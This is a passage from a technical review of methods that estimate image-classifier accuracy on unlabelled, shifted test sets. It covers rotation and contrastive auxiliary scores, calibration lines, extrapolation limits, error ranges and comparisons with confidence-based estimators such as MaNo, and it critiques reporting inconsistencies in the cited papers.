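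The other four backbones all have a lower r than the worst DenseNet seed, so the backbone probably matters. The rotation score of Deng and colleagues varied much less across backbones. Its r was 0.990 for VGG-11 and 0.987 for VGG-19, compared with 0.816 and 0.863 here. The synthetic test sets differed, which could explain some of the gap.

A higher correlation also does not always come with a lower estimation error. With λ = 0.1, r is high at 0.946, but the error is 2.87 points, the largest in the table. With λ = 0.01, r falls to 0.872, but the error is only 0.91 points. This is probably because the two columns measure different things. The correlation is computed over 400 synthetic test sets. The paper calls the error a mean, but the baseline value of 0.49 is the error on CIFAR-10.1 alone, so the error column seems to measure how close the calibration line came to one natural test set. A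 line fitted to widely scattered points can come close to a single test set by chance.

CIFAR-10.1 is also small, with about 2,000 images, so the classifier's measured accuracy on it has a standard error of about 0.9 points. That is larger than most of the errors in the table, and differences such as 0.49 against 0.65 are too small to rank the settings. The paper recommends small values of λ, even though λ = 1, with an r of 0.953 and an error of 0.71, did better on both measures than λ = 0.01.

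The paper also contains some reporting mistakes. For CIFAR-10, it gives r as 0.957 and ρ as 0.953 in some places and the reverse in others. The runs with λ = 1 and λ = 0.001 have the same r and ρ to three decimals, which may be a copying error. If it is, the correlation for λ = 1 is unknown.

### What the contrastive task costs the classifier

*CAME* claims that the contrastive task doesn't make the classifier worse, based on what it calls an "apple-to-apple comparison" with classifiers trained without a second task. However, the figures for those classifiers come from the earlier paper by Deng and Zheng, so different research groups trained the two sets of networks. The table below adds the networks that Deng and colleagues trained with rotation. All three papers used a LeNet-5 for digits and a ResNet-50 for Pascal, Caltech and ImageNet photographs from the same 12 classes.

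| Test set | No second task (%) | With rotation (%) | With contrastive task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 25.46 | 23.06 | 23.42 |
| USPS | 64.08 | 65.52 | 88.64 |
| Pascal | 86.13 | 86.43 | 85.04 |
| Caltech | 93.40 | 92.61 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet | 88.83 | 87.83 | 82.66 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | – | 88.15 | 80.80 |

With the contrastive task, accuracy was lower on three of the five test sets that allow a comparison with plain training, and higher on the other two. The drops on SVHN and Pascal are negligible. On ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 6.2 points lower, increasing the number of mistakes by more than half. On USPS it was 24.6 points higher. The USPS and ImageNet differences are large by comparison with those between the plain and rotation networks, which never exceed 2.4 points. But the two papers that the plain and rotation networks come from share authors and probably code, and networks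 from another group could differ more for reasons unrelated to the contrastive task.

The CIFAR-10.1 figures are a second warning sign. Both papers trained a DenseNet-40 with the same growth rate on CIFAR-10, but the contrastive version was 7.35 points less accurate than the rotation version. Too little training is an unlikely cause, because *CAME* trained for 300 passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.1 that fell tenfold after 150 passes and again after 225. Deng and colleagues don't give a CIFAR-10 schedule in their main text, so a full comparison isn't possible.

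The labelled images may have been treated differently. Classifiers usually do better on CIFAR-10 when training includes small random shifts and mirror images, but the training details in *CAME* list neither for the labelled images. Leaving them out could lower accuracy by a few points.

The contrastive task could also do harm directly. In a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, each image shares its class with about 13 of the others. The contrastive loss treats those 13 as negatives and makes their features less similar to the image's, although the class loss is lower when they are alike. The separate projection head should reduce this conflict somewhat. The contrastive loss also has a weight of only 0.001, so it seems unlikely to cause a seven-point drop by itself.

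The paper's tables leave out accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, which would show whether the contrastive network was weaker everywhere or only under shift. A direct test would be to train the same network with λ = 0 and λ = 0.001, using several seeds for each, with everything else unchanged. Without this test, the claim that contrastive training is harmless has much weaker support than the same claim for rotation.

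A better estimate doesn't make up for a worse classifier. On CIFAR-10.1, choosing the contrastive network over the rotation network would improve the precision of the estimate by about three points but lower the classifier's accuracy by seven.

Contrastive pretraining followed by fine-tuning did worse still. That network classified only 61.20% of CIFAR-10.1 correctly, although its contrastive accuracy (94.87%) was higher than the jointly trained network's (88.47%). The network with the higher contrastive accuracy therefore isn't necessarily the better classifier, and each network needs its own calibration line.

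### Later self-supervised scores

*CAME* lists the need for joint training as a limitation, because it rules out classifiers that are already finished. Its research group then moved away from auxiliary tasks. Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation*, count a separate self-supervised objective among the costs they want to avoid. They use only the classifier's raw outputs, called logits, from which they compute an energy for each image:

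Z(x) = −T ln Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T),

where fⱼ(x) is the logit for class j and T is a temperature. Large logits give a low energy, and correctly classified images tend to have lower energies than misclassified ones. The score for a test set combines the energies of all its images, and a calibration line turns it into an accuracy estimate.

Across synthetic CIFAR-10 test sets, this score explained an average of 97.3% of the variance in accuracy over three networks. That corresponds to an r of about 0.986, higher than any contrastive result in the table of settings above. But the networks and test sets differ, and Peng and colleagues didn't include rotation or *CAME* among their baselines, so their results don't show which approach is better on the same classifier.

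The energy score has a size problem of its own. As printed, its formula is

MDE = ln Σᵢ exp(Z(xᵢ)) − (1/m) Σᵢ Z(xᵢ)

for m test images, after a little rearranging. Repeating every image five times would leave accuracy unchanged but add ln 5 = 1.6 to the score. Calibration and test sets therefore need the same number of images, or a correction for the difference.

Two other recent methods use self-supervised tasks to answer related questions, but neither follows one fixed classifier across test sets. Zhang and colleagues propose a label-free measure of how much the altered copies of different images overlap, and use it to choose among contrastively trained models. *Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task* (2025) estimates how well a self-supervised task will prepare a network for a later classification task. In one test on Office-31, a collection of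 office objects photographed in different settings, it used 155 labelled and 1,550 unlabelled images from different sources. The estimates had a correlation of 0.674 with actual performance and explained about 45% of its variance.

Research on accuracy estimation has largely taken other approaches, such as the confidence corrections of Li and colleagues. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) addresses the case where both the classifier and the test set are new. It trains one evaluator on a range of reference models and adapts only a small set of numbers to each new model. The paper criticizes earlier estimators because they have to be rebuilt for every model. This criticism applies even more to joint training, where the classifier has to be rebuilt too.

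Masked reconstruction, in which a network fills in hidden parts of an image, could in principle also provide a score, since its output can be compared with the original pixels. There seems to be no published test of it as a proxy for one classifier's accuracy across shifted test sets. Reconstruction error would also be harder to use than a share of right answers. A blurred or plain image has little detail to restore, so the error could be lower on images that the classifier is more likely to get wrong.

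## From auxiliary score to accuracy estimate

An auxiliary score of 80% doesn't mean that the classifier is right 80% of the time. The two tasks have different numbers of possible answers and differ in difficulty, so the score needs converting. The procedure is the same for rotation and contrastive tasks:

1. Take a set of labelled images that the network didn't see in training, and make many transformed versions of the whole set. These are the calibration sets.
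2. Run the network on every calibration set and record both its auxiliary score and its classification accuracy.
3. Fit a straight line (the calibration line) through the resulting points.
4. Measure the auxiliary score on the new, unlabelled test set and read the accuracy estimate off the line.

The labelled images in step 1 are called the seed set. Deng and Zheng take theirs from the same source as the training data but exclude the training images, since a network usually does better on images it has trained on. The transformed versions keep the seed set's labels.

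With 500 calibration sets of 10,000 images each, rotation scoring takes 20 million passes through the network. It is needed only once per classifier. After that, a hospital needs only the network and the two numbers that define the line.

### Fitting the line

The line is

a_cls = w₁·a_aux + w₀,

where a_aux is the auxiliary score, a_cls the classification accuracy, w₁ the slope and w₀ the intercept. Deng and colleagues fit it with Huber's robust regression, which limits the influence of outlying calibration sets. Ordinary regression minimises the sum of squared residuals, where a residual e is the vertical distance from a point to the line. Huber's method replaces the square with

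H(e) = ½e² if |e| ≤ δ, and δ(|e| − ½δ) otherwise,

where δ is a chosen threshold. With δ = 2 points, a residual of 1 point costs 0.5 and a residual of 10 points costs 18. With ½e² throughout, the residual of 10 would cost 50, and a few such sets could tilt the whole line. A calibration set of steeply tilted images might be an outlier of this kind for rotation. The method offers no protection if the new test set is itself an outlier.

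For example, the two CIFAR-10 estimates in *CAME* imply a slope of 0.732 and an intercept of 15.6, so a contrastive accuracy of 80.6% gives an estimated classifier accuracy of 0.732 × 80.6 + 15.6 = 74.6%.

### Why variety matters more than number

A line has only two parameters, so it doesn't take many points to fit one. If the points scatter around the line with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the line's height at score s is about

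SE(s) = σ √(1/n + (s − s̄)² / Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²),

where n is the number of calibration sets, sᵢ their scores and s̄ the mean score. Suppose σ is 4 points. With 200 sets, the standard error is 0.28 points in the middle of the scores and 0.63 points two standard deviations away from it. Going to 1,000 sets would bring these down to 0.13 and 0.28, which is hardly worth the trouble when the estimates miss by several points anyway. This fits what Deng and colleagues observed: their errors settled down at around 200 sets. Deng and Zheng, who used feature distance instead of an auxiliary score, got good results from a line with as few as 50.

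The formula assumes that the scatter is independent from set to set, and it probably isn't. Blurred sets may all lie somewhat above the line and noisy sets somewhat below it. Each family of transformations would then have its own offset, and making more blurred sets wouldn't average out the blur offset.

Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 4 points across families, and individual sets scatter by another 2 points within their family. If we ignore uncertainty in the slope, the typical error on a set from a new family is

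√(4²(1 + 1/F) + 2²(1 + 1/n)),

where F is the number of families in the calibration sets. With 200 sets from one family, this is 6.0 points. With 200 sets from five families it is 4.8, and with 1,000 sets from five families it is still 4.8. Most of what remains is the new family's own offset, which calibration can only remove if some of the calibration sets resemble the new data.

The digit results of Deng and colleagues seem to be an example of this. They made all 1,000 of their digit calibration sets by pasting photographs behind MNIST digits. The resulting line was off by 1.8 points on SVHN, where the digits also appear in photographs, but by 12.4 points on USPS, which consists of scanned handwriting. More varied calibration sets don't guarantee an accurate estimate either. Deng and Zheng combined new backgrounds with three of six other transformations, and their line based on feature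 distance was off by 13.9 points on USPS.

The 2023 competition on CIFAR-10 classifiers gives a sense of how well accuracy can be estimated with many calibration sets. Entrants received 1,000 of them, all made from the same CIFAR-10 test images, and had to estimate accuracy on 100 hidden test sets. *K-Means Clustering Based Feature Consistency Alignment for Label-Free Model Evaluation* (Miao, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports an RMSE of 10.7 points for the best baseline. The entry it describes, which combined several estimators, came second with 6.9 points.

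### Rotation estimates against the truth

Deng and colleagues tested their lines on six real test sets, using one network for each training set:

| Training set | Test set | Estimate (%) | True accuracy (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVHN | 24.84 | 23.06 | +1.78 |
| MNIST | USPS | 53.10 | 65.52 | −12.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 91.89 | 88.15 | +3.74 |
| COCO | Caltech | 90.70 | 92.61 | −1.91 |
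| COCO | Pascal | 89.29 | 86.43 | +2.86 |
| COCO | ImageNet | 90.98 | 87.83 | +3.15 |

Five of the six errors are below 4 points. For the three COCO test sets, the paper reports an RMSE of 2.68 points, but the true accuracies differ little. Using their mean, 88.96%, as the estimate for all three sets would give an RMSE of 2.65 points, slightly better than the method. The true mean can't be known without labels, so this isn't a rival method, but the comparison shows that rotation did not help distinguish the three sets. The estimates span 1.7 points while the true accuracies span 6.2, and the highest estimate is for ImageNet, although the classifier did best on Caltech.

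The estimate has a similar problem on CIFAR-10.1. The classifier's accuracy was 94.75% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set and 6.60 points lower on CIFAR-10.1. The estimate implies a drop of 2.86 points, which is only 43% of the real one but still closer than assuming no change.

On digits, the method's RMSE over SVHN and USPS is 8.87 points, compared with 21.2 for predicting the mean of their true accuracies for both. Rotation accuracy clearly separated a test set on which the classifier mostly fails from one on which it mostly succeeds. The method seems to work better for large differences in accuracy than for small ones, though six test sets are too few to be sure.

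The same paper compares the line with simple confidence rules, which count a prediction as correct if the classifier's confidence is above a fixed threshold, or if the entropy of its output probabilities is below a fixed threshold. Three of the four rules beat rotation on CIFAR-10.1, but on digits all four did much worse, with RMSEs of 16.7 to 24.9 points. One rule had an RMSE of only 0.41 points on the COCO sets but was off by 5.65 points on CIFAR-10.1, and without labels there is no obvious way to tell which threshold to use.

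### Transformations missing from the calibration sets

Researchers can also test a line on known photographs altered in new ways. Deng and colleagues tested the line for their COCO classifier with four transformations that they had left out of the calibration sets. They made the "A" versions of Caltech, Pascal and ImageNet by blanking out part of each image and reducing the number of colour levels, and the "B" versions by adding dark specks and smoothing the image.

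The error was 0.01 points on Caltech-A, 2.95 on Caltech-B and 6.35 on Pascal-A. According to the paper, even the Pascal-A estimate gives a general idea of how the classifier behaves. That may be so, but an error of this size could lead someone to misjudge whether a classifier is good enough to use. The B versions are also a weaker test than they appear, because the calibration sets already included several kinds of noise and blur.

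On four further natural test sets with different kinds of shift, the RMSE was 3.07 points. Together with the results on the original three sets, this suggests that errors of around 3 points are normal for this classifier on natural photographs. These results are little evidence about classifiers with larger drops in accuracy, such as the tumour detector that lost 23 points at a new hospital.

### Contrastive estimates against the truth

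The errors in *CAME* are much smaller:

| Test set | Contrastive accuracy (%) | Estimate (%) | True accuracy (%) | Reported error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 14.19 | 23.94 | 23.42 | 0.52 |
| USPS | 42.98 | 88.40 | 88.64 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 88.47 | 80.31 | 80.80 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 80.60 | 74.55 | 73.71 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 98.74 | 45.70 | 48.04 | 2.34 |
| Caltech | 98.43 | 96.88 | 96.08 | 0.80 |
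| Pascal | 91.74 | 85.89 | 85.04 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 90.02 | 83.47 | 82.66 | 0.81 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 82.83 | 42.51 | 40.41 | 2.50 |

The three COCO estimates are in the right order, and giving all three sets their true mean accuracy would have produced an RMSE of 5.8 points. These results look excellent, but there are several reasons to be careful.

In this experiment, CIFAR-10-C comprised 95 corrupted test sets. The reported error is supposed to be a mean absolute error, yet it equals the difference between the average estimate and the average true accuracy (74.55 − 73.71 = 0.84). The two quantities are equal only if all the estimates are off in the same direction, because otherwise errors cancel in the averages. If one estimate is 10 points too high and another is 9 points too low, the averages differ by half a point, while the mean absolute error is 9.5.

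The calibration sets scatter so much that it is hard to believe all 95 estimates were too high and yet only 0.84 points off on average. The error reported for CIFAR-100-C also equals the difference between the averages (48.04 − 45.70 = 2.34). For TinyImageNet-C, the averages differ by 2.10 but the reported error is 2.50, so either this one is a real mean absolute error or one of the numbers is wrong. The paper gives no errors for individual corrupted sets, so someone with a single foggy or blurred test set can't tell from it how large an error to expect.

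The three COCO pairs of contrastive accuracy and estimate don't lie on one line, as they would if the estimates came from a single calibration line. A line through the Caltech and ImageNet pairs gives 86.21% for Pascal, but the table lists 85.89%, and rounding can't explain a gap of 0.32 points. The estimates may come from the soft version of the contrastive score, while the table lists the ordinary one.

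The three errors are also oddly similar, at +0.80, +0.85 and +0.81. The ImageNet set seems to have 600 images, since the accuracies reported for it are multiples of 1/600. One image classified differently would change the accuracy by 0.17 points, which is more than the spread of the three errors. With so few images, even a perfectly fitted line would typically miss by about a point. One or two errors below a point could easily be luck, but three nearly identical ones are a reason to replicate the result.

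### Comparing methods on different classifiers

*CAME* claims to reduce the estimation error by about 47% on average compared with the best earlier method. At least some of the figures in this comparison come from different classifiers, which other researchers had trained. The rotation row in *CAME* has exactly the errors in the rotation table above, from 1.78 points on SVHN to 3.15 on ImageNet. Its feature-distance row matches the errors reported by Deng and Zheng on digits and COCO photographs.

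This matters most on USPS, where the contrastive estimate was off by 0.24 points and the rotation estimate by 12.42. The contrastive network was also 23 points more accurate on USPS than the rotation network. The smaller error might come from a better auxiliary score, from a classifier whose accuracy was easier to predict, or from the different calibration sets, which combined new backgrounds with other transformations. Computing feature distance and confidence on the contrastive networks would have removed the difference in classifiers without any retraining.

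### Outside the calibrated range

A line continues forever in both directions, but accuracy stays between 0 and 100%. The two digit estimates in *CAME* show how soon this becomes a problem. SVHN has a contrastive accuracy of 14.19% and an estimate of 23.94%, and USPS has 42.98% and 88.40%. If both lie on the same line, its slope is

w₁ = (88.40 − 23.94) / (42.98 − 14.19) = 2.24,

and its intercept is −7.8. The estimate reaches 100% at a contrastive accuracy of about 48%, only 5 points above USPS. A test set with a contrastive accuracy of 60% would get an estimate of 127%. At the other end, anything below about 3.5% gives a negative accuracy. With this slope, an error of 1 point in the score changes the estimate by 2.24 points.

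Impossible estimates are easy to notice, but a plausible estimate can also come from a part of the line that no calibration set supports. The plotted CIFAR-10 calibration sets for the contrastive task have contrastive accuracies of roughly 20% to 70%. CIFAR-10.1 (88.47%) and the CIFAR-10-C average (80.60%) are both well above this range. The line happened to predict accuracy well on CIFAR-10.1, but the calibration data couldn't have shown whether the relationship bends above 70%. The standard error formula doesn't cover this risk because it assumes a linear relationship.

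The gap arises because every CIFAR-10 calibration set in that experiment went through three transformations, so none was nearly clean. Adding the untouched seed set and some mildly altered versions would fill in the upper end with almost no extra work.

Chance levels are another reason to expect a bend. If a shift destroys all useful information in the images, rotation accuracy falls to about 25%, and accuracy on ten equally common classes falls to about 10%. For their DenseNet-40 on clean CIFAR-10 images, Deng and colleagues report 91.28% on rotation and 94.75% on classification. A straight line from the chance levels to these clean-image results has a slope of 1.28 and reaches 100% classification accuracy at a rotation accuracy of 95.4%. It would therefore predict accuracies above 100% for test sets that are a little easier to orient than CIFAR-10.

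Near chance level, the auxiliary score no longer helps predict classifier accuracy. Two test sets with 25% rotation accuracy get the same estimate, even if the classifier is right on 10% of one and 40% of the other. The same problem occurs near the ceiling, as with the contrastive accuracy of 98.74% on CIFAR-100-C. Subtracting the chance level from the score doesn't help, because the fitted line shifts with it and gives the same estimates.

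Fitting the line to ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is the accuracy, instead of to a itself keeps every estimate between 0 and 100%. This assumes a particular curve instead of a straight line, and that assumption also needs checking on calibration sets. Capping impossible estimates at 100% is worse, since it hides evidence that the straight line doesn't hold there. When the score lies outside the range of the calibration sets, it is better to give no estimate, or at least to mark the estimate as an extrapolation.

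### Error ranges from held-out transformations

An estimate of 85% is of limited use without an error range. Fitting the line to a random subset of the calibration sets and testing it on the rest gives a range that is too narrow. The held-out sets closely resemble some of the sets used for fitting, such as those with the same blur at a slightly different strength, whereas data from a new hospital may not resemble any of them.

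Public code can make the test even easier. uithub's *Meta set*, a mirror of the code released by Deng and Zheng, includes a script that fits a line to all but the first 30 calibration sets, then reports errors on a "validation set" of 30 taken from the sets used for the fit. With many calibration sets, this overlap changes the error only slightly because 30 points have little effect on the fitted line. The published results on real test sets don't depend on it. But anyone who reuses the script to get an error range should remove the overlap and also change how the script chooses the validation sets.

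A stricter test leaves out whole families of transformations. The evaluator groups the calibration sets into families such as noise, blur, weather, colour changes and new backgrounds, then fits the line to all but one family. The evaluator uses that line to estimate the accuracy on every set in the omitted family, records the largest error, and repeats this for each family.

When calibration sets combine several transformations, leaving one transformation out means removing every set that contains it. If each set uses three out of seven transformations, this removes 3/7 of the sets, or about 182 of the 425 that Deng and colleagues made this way for CIFAR-10. The remaining 243 are still enough to fit a line.

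Suppose the largest errors are 5 points for noise, 3 for blur, 6 for weather, 2 for colour changes and 9 for backgrounds. An estimate of 85% would then have a range of 76% to 94%. If the new data were a sixth family drawn from the same pool as the other five, the chance that its largest error exceeds 9 points would be one in six. With 19 families, the chance of exceeding the largest error would be one in 20. The number of families therefore limits how much confidence we can have in the range, and adding a thousand sets from the same five families wouldn't change that limit.

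Even this range is probably too narrow for natural shift. The calibration sets are all made from the same images, and adding blur or noise to those images doesn't reproduce the effect of photographing different objects with a different camera. Any available labelled natural test set should count as a separate family. Including USPS in this way would have widened the range for the digit classifier trained with rotation to at least 12 points on either side.

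## How well the score tracks accuracy under different kinds of shift

Researchers who develop other estimators often use the rotation score as a baseline, which checks the results of the group that proposed it. In *MANO*, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) compared the rotation score with average confidence, their own estimator (MaNo) and nine others. They used 12 benchmarks covering synthetic, subpopulation and natural shift, and three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the wider WRN-50-2). They did not include contrastive accuracy.

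The main results are R² and ρ between each estimator's scores and the true accuracies across test sets. R² shows how small the error of a calibrated estimate could be at best, though neither statistic measures that error. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best-fitting line typically misses by 8 points when R² is 0.84, by 5.7 points when it is 0.92 and by 1.3 points when it is 0.996.

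A linear fit between average confidence and accuracy can have a high R² and still not hold on new data. For ResNet-18 on corrupted ImageNet images, the R² was 0.979. Xie and colleagues then applied ten other corruptions to a newly collected ImageNet test set, and the results fell along a clearly different line. They did not run this test on rotation prediction.

The table gives the mean R² over the three networks.

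| Shift | Benchmark | Rotation | Average confidence | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | CIFAR-10 | 0.840 | 0.916 | 0.996 |
| Synthetic | CIFAR-100 | 0.897 | 0.935 | 0.996 |
| Synthetic | Tiny ImageNet | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.980 |
| Synthetic | ImageNet | – | 0.981 | 0.993 |
| Subpopulation | Entity-13 | 0.933 | 0.818 | 0.992 |
| Subpopulation | Entity-30 | 0.955 | 0.782 | 0.989 |
| Subpopulation | Living-17 | 0.897 | 0.907 | 0.972 |
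| Subpopulation | Nonliving-26 | 0.913 | 0.848 | 0.977 |
| Natural | PACS | 0.849 | 0.437 | 0.891 |
| Natural | Office-Home | 0.832 | 0.768 | 0.855 |
| Natural | DomainNet | 0.588 | 0.671 | 0.902 |

These means are calculated from the results for the individual networks, because some of the averages printed in the paper are wrong. For rotation on Living-17, the printed average is 0.933, but the three results are 0.876, 0.906 and 0.909, which average 0.897. With the corrected average, rotation is slightly behind confidence on this benchmark instead of ahead.

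### Corrupted images

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, rotation-prediction accuracy tracks classifier accuracy less closely than average confidence does, as Yu and colleagues had also found. The two groups trained for the same number of epochs with the same learning rate, so their results aren't fully independent. Still, both found an R² for rotation on CIFAR-10 well below the 0.95 that Deng and colleagues reported.

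Confidence also ranks the test sets better than rotation does. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues report a mean ρ of 0.987 for confidence and 0.926 for rotation.

On Tiny ImageNet the order is reversed, with rotation ahead of confidence, but the results probably contain a copying error. The R² values for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are identical to three decimals for rotation, confidence and three other estimators, which is very unlikely for two different networks. The WRN-50-2 results don't have this problem, and they also put rotation ahead, with an R² of 0.878 against 0.757 for confidence.

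Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) reuse many of these results in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*. They write that rotation does well under natural shift but drops dramatically under synthetic shift, from second place to eighth. Yet its R² is higher under synthetic shift, averaging 0.85 on their synthetic benchmarks with a rotation result and 0.77 on their natural ones. Its rank falls because the other estimators do so much better under synthetic shift.

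### Unseen subtypes

The four subpopulation benchmarks come from the BREEDS collection of Santurkar and colleagues, and the number in each name is the number of broad classes. Rotation tracks accuracy better than confidence on three of the four, by a margin that depends on the network. Averaged over all four, R² is 0.92 for rotation and 0.76 for confidence with ResNet-18, 0.93 and 0.83 with ResNet-50, and 0.93 and 0.92 with WRN-50-2. The largest gap is for ResNet-18 on Entity-30, where R² is 0.964 for rotation and 0.570 for confidence.

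These results may also be weak evidence about subpopulation shift. Xie and colleagues built the test sets from corrupted ImageNet images, and each point in their Entity-13 plot is one corruption at one severity. The corruption changes from one test set to the next, but the subtypes seem to stay the same. If so, R² mainly measures how well a score tracks the effect of corruption on accuracy for images of unfamiliar subtypes. Testing whether the score responds to the unfamiliar subtypes themselves would require comparing familiar and unfamiliar subtypes under the same corruption.

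### Images from other sources

PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A network learns from one style and then classifies the others. Rotation has its clearest advantage over confidence here, with a mean R² of 0.849 against 0.437. Xie and colleagues found that ResNet-18's confidence was poorly calibrated on PACS, meaning it didn't match how often the network was right. Rotation doesn't use the class probabilities, so overconfidence about classes can't distort it directly.

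The auxiliary-task score's advantage over confidence depends on the dataset. Confidence tracks accuracy better on DomainNet, a larger collection of images in several styles, and much better on RxRx1, a cell-microscopy benchmark.

The natural-shift results also come from few data points. The rank correlations for PACS and Office-Home are consistent with 12 points each, or three test styles for each of four training styles. For 12 independent points with an R² of 0.83, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.95, so the gap of 0.06 between rotation and confidence on Office-Home is too small to mean much. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap on PACS with ResNet-50, between 0.860 for rotation and 0.070 for confidence.

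The 12 points also come from four different classifiers, each trained on one style. A network trained on sketches might be more confident at the same accuracy than one trained on photographs. This would lower the R² for confidence even if confidence followed accuracy closely within each network. The problem doesn't arise when estimating a single classifier's accuracy on new data, so the PACS results may understate how well confidence would work in that case.

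Xie and colleagues' gradient paper adds two natural benchmarks. On Office-31, the average R² is 0.574 for rotation and 0.493 for confidence, apparently from six points per network. On the tumour patches from *WILDS*, it is 0.910 for rotation and 0.944 for confidence, but apparently from only three points, judging by the rank correlations. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would reach an R² of 0.91 or more about 19% of the time. These results are therefore almost no evidence on whether rotation could have been used to warn the hospital whose slides reduced accuracy to 70%.

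### How much newer estimators improve on rotation

MaNo needs only the classifier's logits. It converts the K logits for each image into K numbers pᵢₖ that add up to 1, and combines them over all N images:

S = ((1/NK) Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ⁴)^¼.

With four classes, S is 0.71 if the classifier puts all its probability on one class for every image, and 0.25 if it always divides it equally among the four. A higher score should therefore mean higher accuracy, as with average confidence.

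MaNo differs mainly in how it converts the logits into probabilities. The usual method, softmax, takes the exponential of each logit q and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which can magnify errors in the logits. MaNo first measures the classifier's confidence on the whole test set by averaging the negative logarithm of the softmax probabilities over all classes and images. This average is large when most classes get almost no probability. If it is above 5, MaNo uses the exponential. Otherwise the classifier seems to have low confidence, and MaNo replaces the exponential with 1 + q + q²/2, which grows more slowly.

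For ResNet-18, MaNo's lead over rotation on natural images depends on making the right choice between the two versions:

| Benchmark | MaNo with exponential | MaNo with polynomial | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.541 | 0.827 | 0.822 |
| Office-Home | 0.926 | 0.777 | 0.822 |

Xie and colleagues tried six thresholds, and 5 was the only one that selected the better version on both benchmarks. They justify 5 with a general probability argument but concede that the rule is heuristic and might not suit other kinds of data. MaNo's advantage on these two benchmarks may therefore come partly from a well-chosen threshold. Even with that threshold, rotation has a higher R² than MaNo on Office-Home for ResNet-50 (0.851 against 0.838) and WRN-50-2 (0.823 against 0.800).

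On DomainNet and on the synthetic and subpopulation benchmarks, the differences are too large for this to matter much. On CIFAR-10, the R² is 0.996, compared with 0.840 for rotation, so the typical distance from the line is about six times smaller.

Xie and colleagues also tested calibrated estimates under natural shift by fitting a line to 90% of the datasets and predicting accuracy on the rest. MaNo again performed best. But with 12 points, such a split leaves only one or two for testing.

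The gradient paper's estimator, GdScore, measures how strongly the test images would change the classifier's last layer in one training step. Since the true labels are missing, it uses the classifier's predicted label when confidence is above 50% and a random label otherwise. A high score suggests low accuracy. GdScore's mean R² on CIFAR-10 is 0.970, far above rotation's, but on Office-Home it is 0.838, almost the same as rotation's 0.832.

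### Combining rotation with another estimator

A weaker estimator can still be useful if it makes different mistakes from a stronger one. Yu and colleagues tested this for ResNet-18 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. For each estimator, they fitted a line that predicts the classifier's error from the score, then checked whether the residuals of different estimators were correlated.

Rotation's residuals correlated with those of average confidence (0.67), average thresholded confidence (0.65) and the agreement score (0.80), which measures how often two separately trained networks give the same answer. When rotation overestimates accuracy on a test set, these estimators usually do too.

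The correlation was only 0.03 with Projection Norm, the estimator that Yu and colleagues proposed. In this method, the classifier labels the test images, and a second network trains on those labels. The score is the distance between that network's weights and the weights of a reference network trained on ordinary training images. A larger distance means a higher predicted error.

Suppose we combine two calibrated estimates with weights w and 1 − w. If their residuals have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation c, the variance of the combined residual is

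w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)cσ₁σ₂.

The last term is the error the two estimates share, which averaging can't remove. Putting the published values into this formula and choosing the best w gives the following results for adding rotation, whose own R² is 0.903:

| Other estimator | Residual correlation with rotation | R² alone | R² with rotation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement score | 0.80 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
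| Average confidence | 0.67 | 0.917 | 0.926 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.65 | 0.934 | 0.937 |
| Projection Norm | 0.03 | 0.978 | 0.982 |

The gains are small throughout. Even with Projection Norm, whose errors are nearly unrelated to rotation's, rotation adds little because its residual variance is more than four times as large. The best weight for rotation is about 18%. A simple average of the two calibrated estimates would have an R² of 0.970, lower than Projection Norm alone.

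Yu and colleagues also averaged Projection Norm with average thresholded confidence, which likewise raised R² from 0.978 to 0.982. Thresholded confidence needs no second task, so these results don't justify training a rotation head just to improve another estimate. But they cover only one network and one dataset. Rotation and confidence could complement each other better on data like PACS, where confidence fails for reasons that may not affect rotation.

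Projection Norm also has weaknesses that rotation might help with. With only 100 test images, its R² on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.978 to 0.466. It tends to overestimate error when the mix of classes changes, because it responds to any difference from the training data, even one that makes the task easier.

### The cost of retraining

The table has no ImageNet result for rotation because getting one would have required retraining the networks. In the gradient paper, Xie and colleagues used public ImageNet models to save training time. Joint training sends four copies of every image through the network, so it needs roughly four times the computation of ordinary training.

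Rotation takes fairly little compute once the network is trained. Projection Norm can start from a finished classifier but has to train a network for each new test set. GdScore avoids most of this computation, and MaNo and average confidence need only the outputs the classifier already produces.

Retraining also makes the comparison harder to interpret. The published descriptions don't specify whether all the scores come from the same network. If the networks differ, that could account for part of the difference in R², since even a new random seed noticeably changed the contrastive correlation in *CAME*.

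Newer types of network may need rotation less. Xie and colleagues repeated six benchmarks with a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, but left rotation out. Average confidence did much better than with the older networks on the benchmarks where rotation had been ahead:

| Benchmark | Rotation, older networks | Confidence, older networks | Confidence, newer networks |
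|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.849 | 0.437 | 0.806 |
| Office-Home | 0.832 | 0.768 | 0.866 |
| Entity-13 | 0.933 | 0.818 | 0.937 |
| Entity-30 | 0.955 | 0.782 | 0.959 |

With these networks, confidence had a slightly higher mean R² than MaNo on PACS and Office-Home. Rotation's advantage may therefore come largely from the unreliable confidence of the older ResNets. Training a vision transformer jointly with rotation and scoring it on the same test sets would show whether it does.

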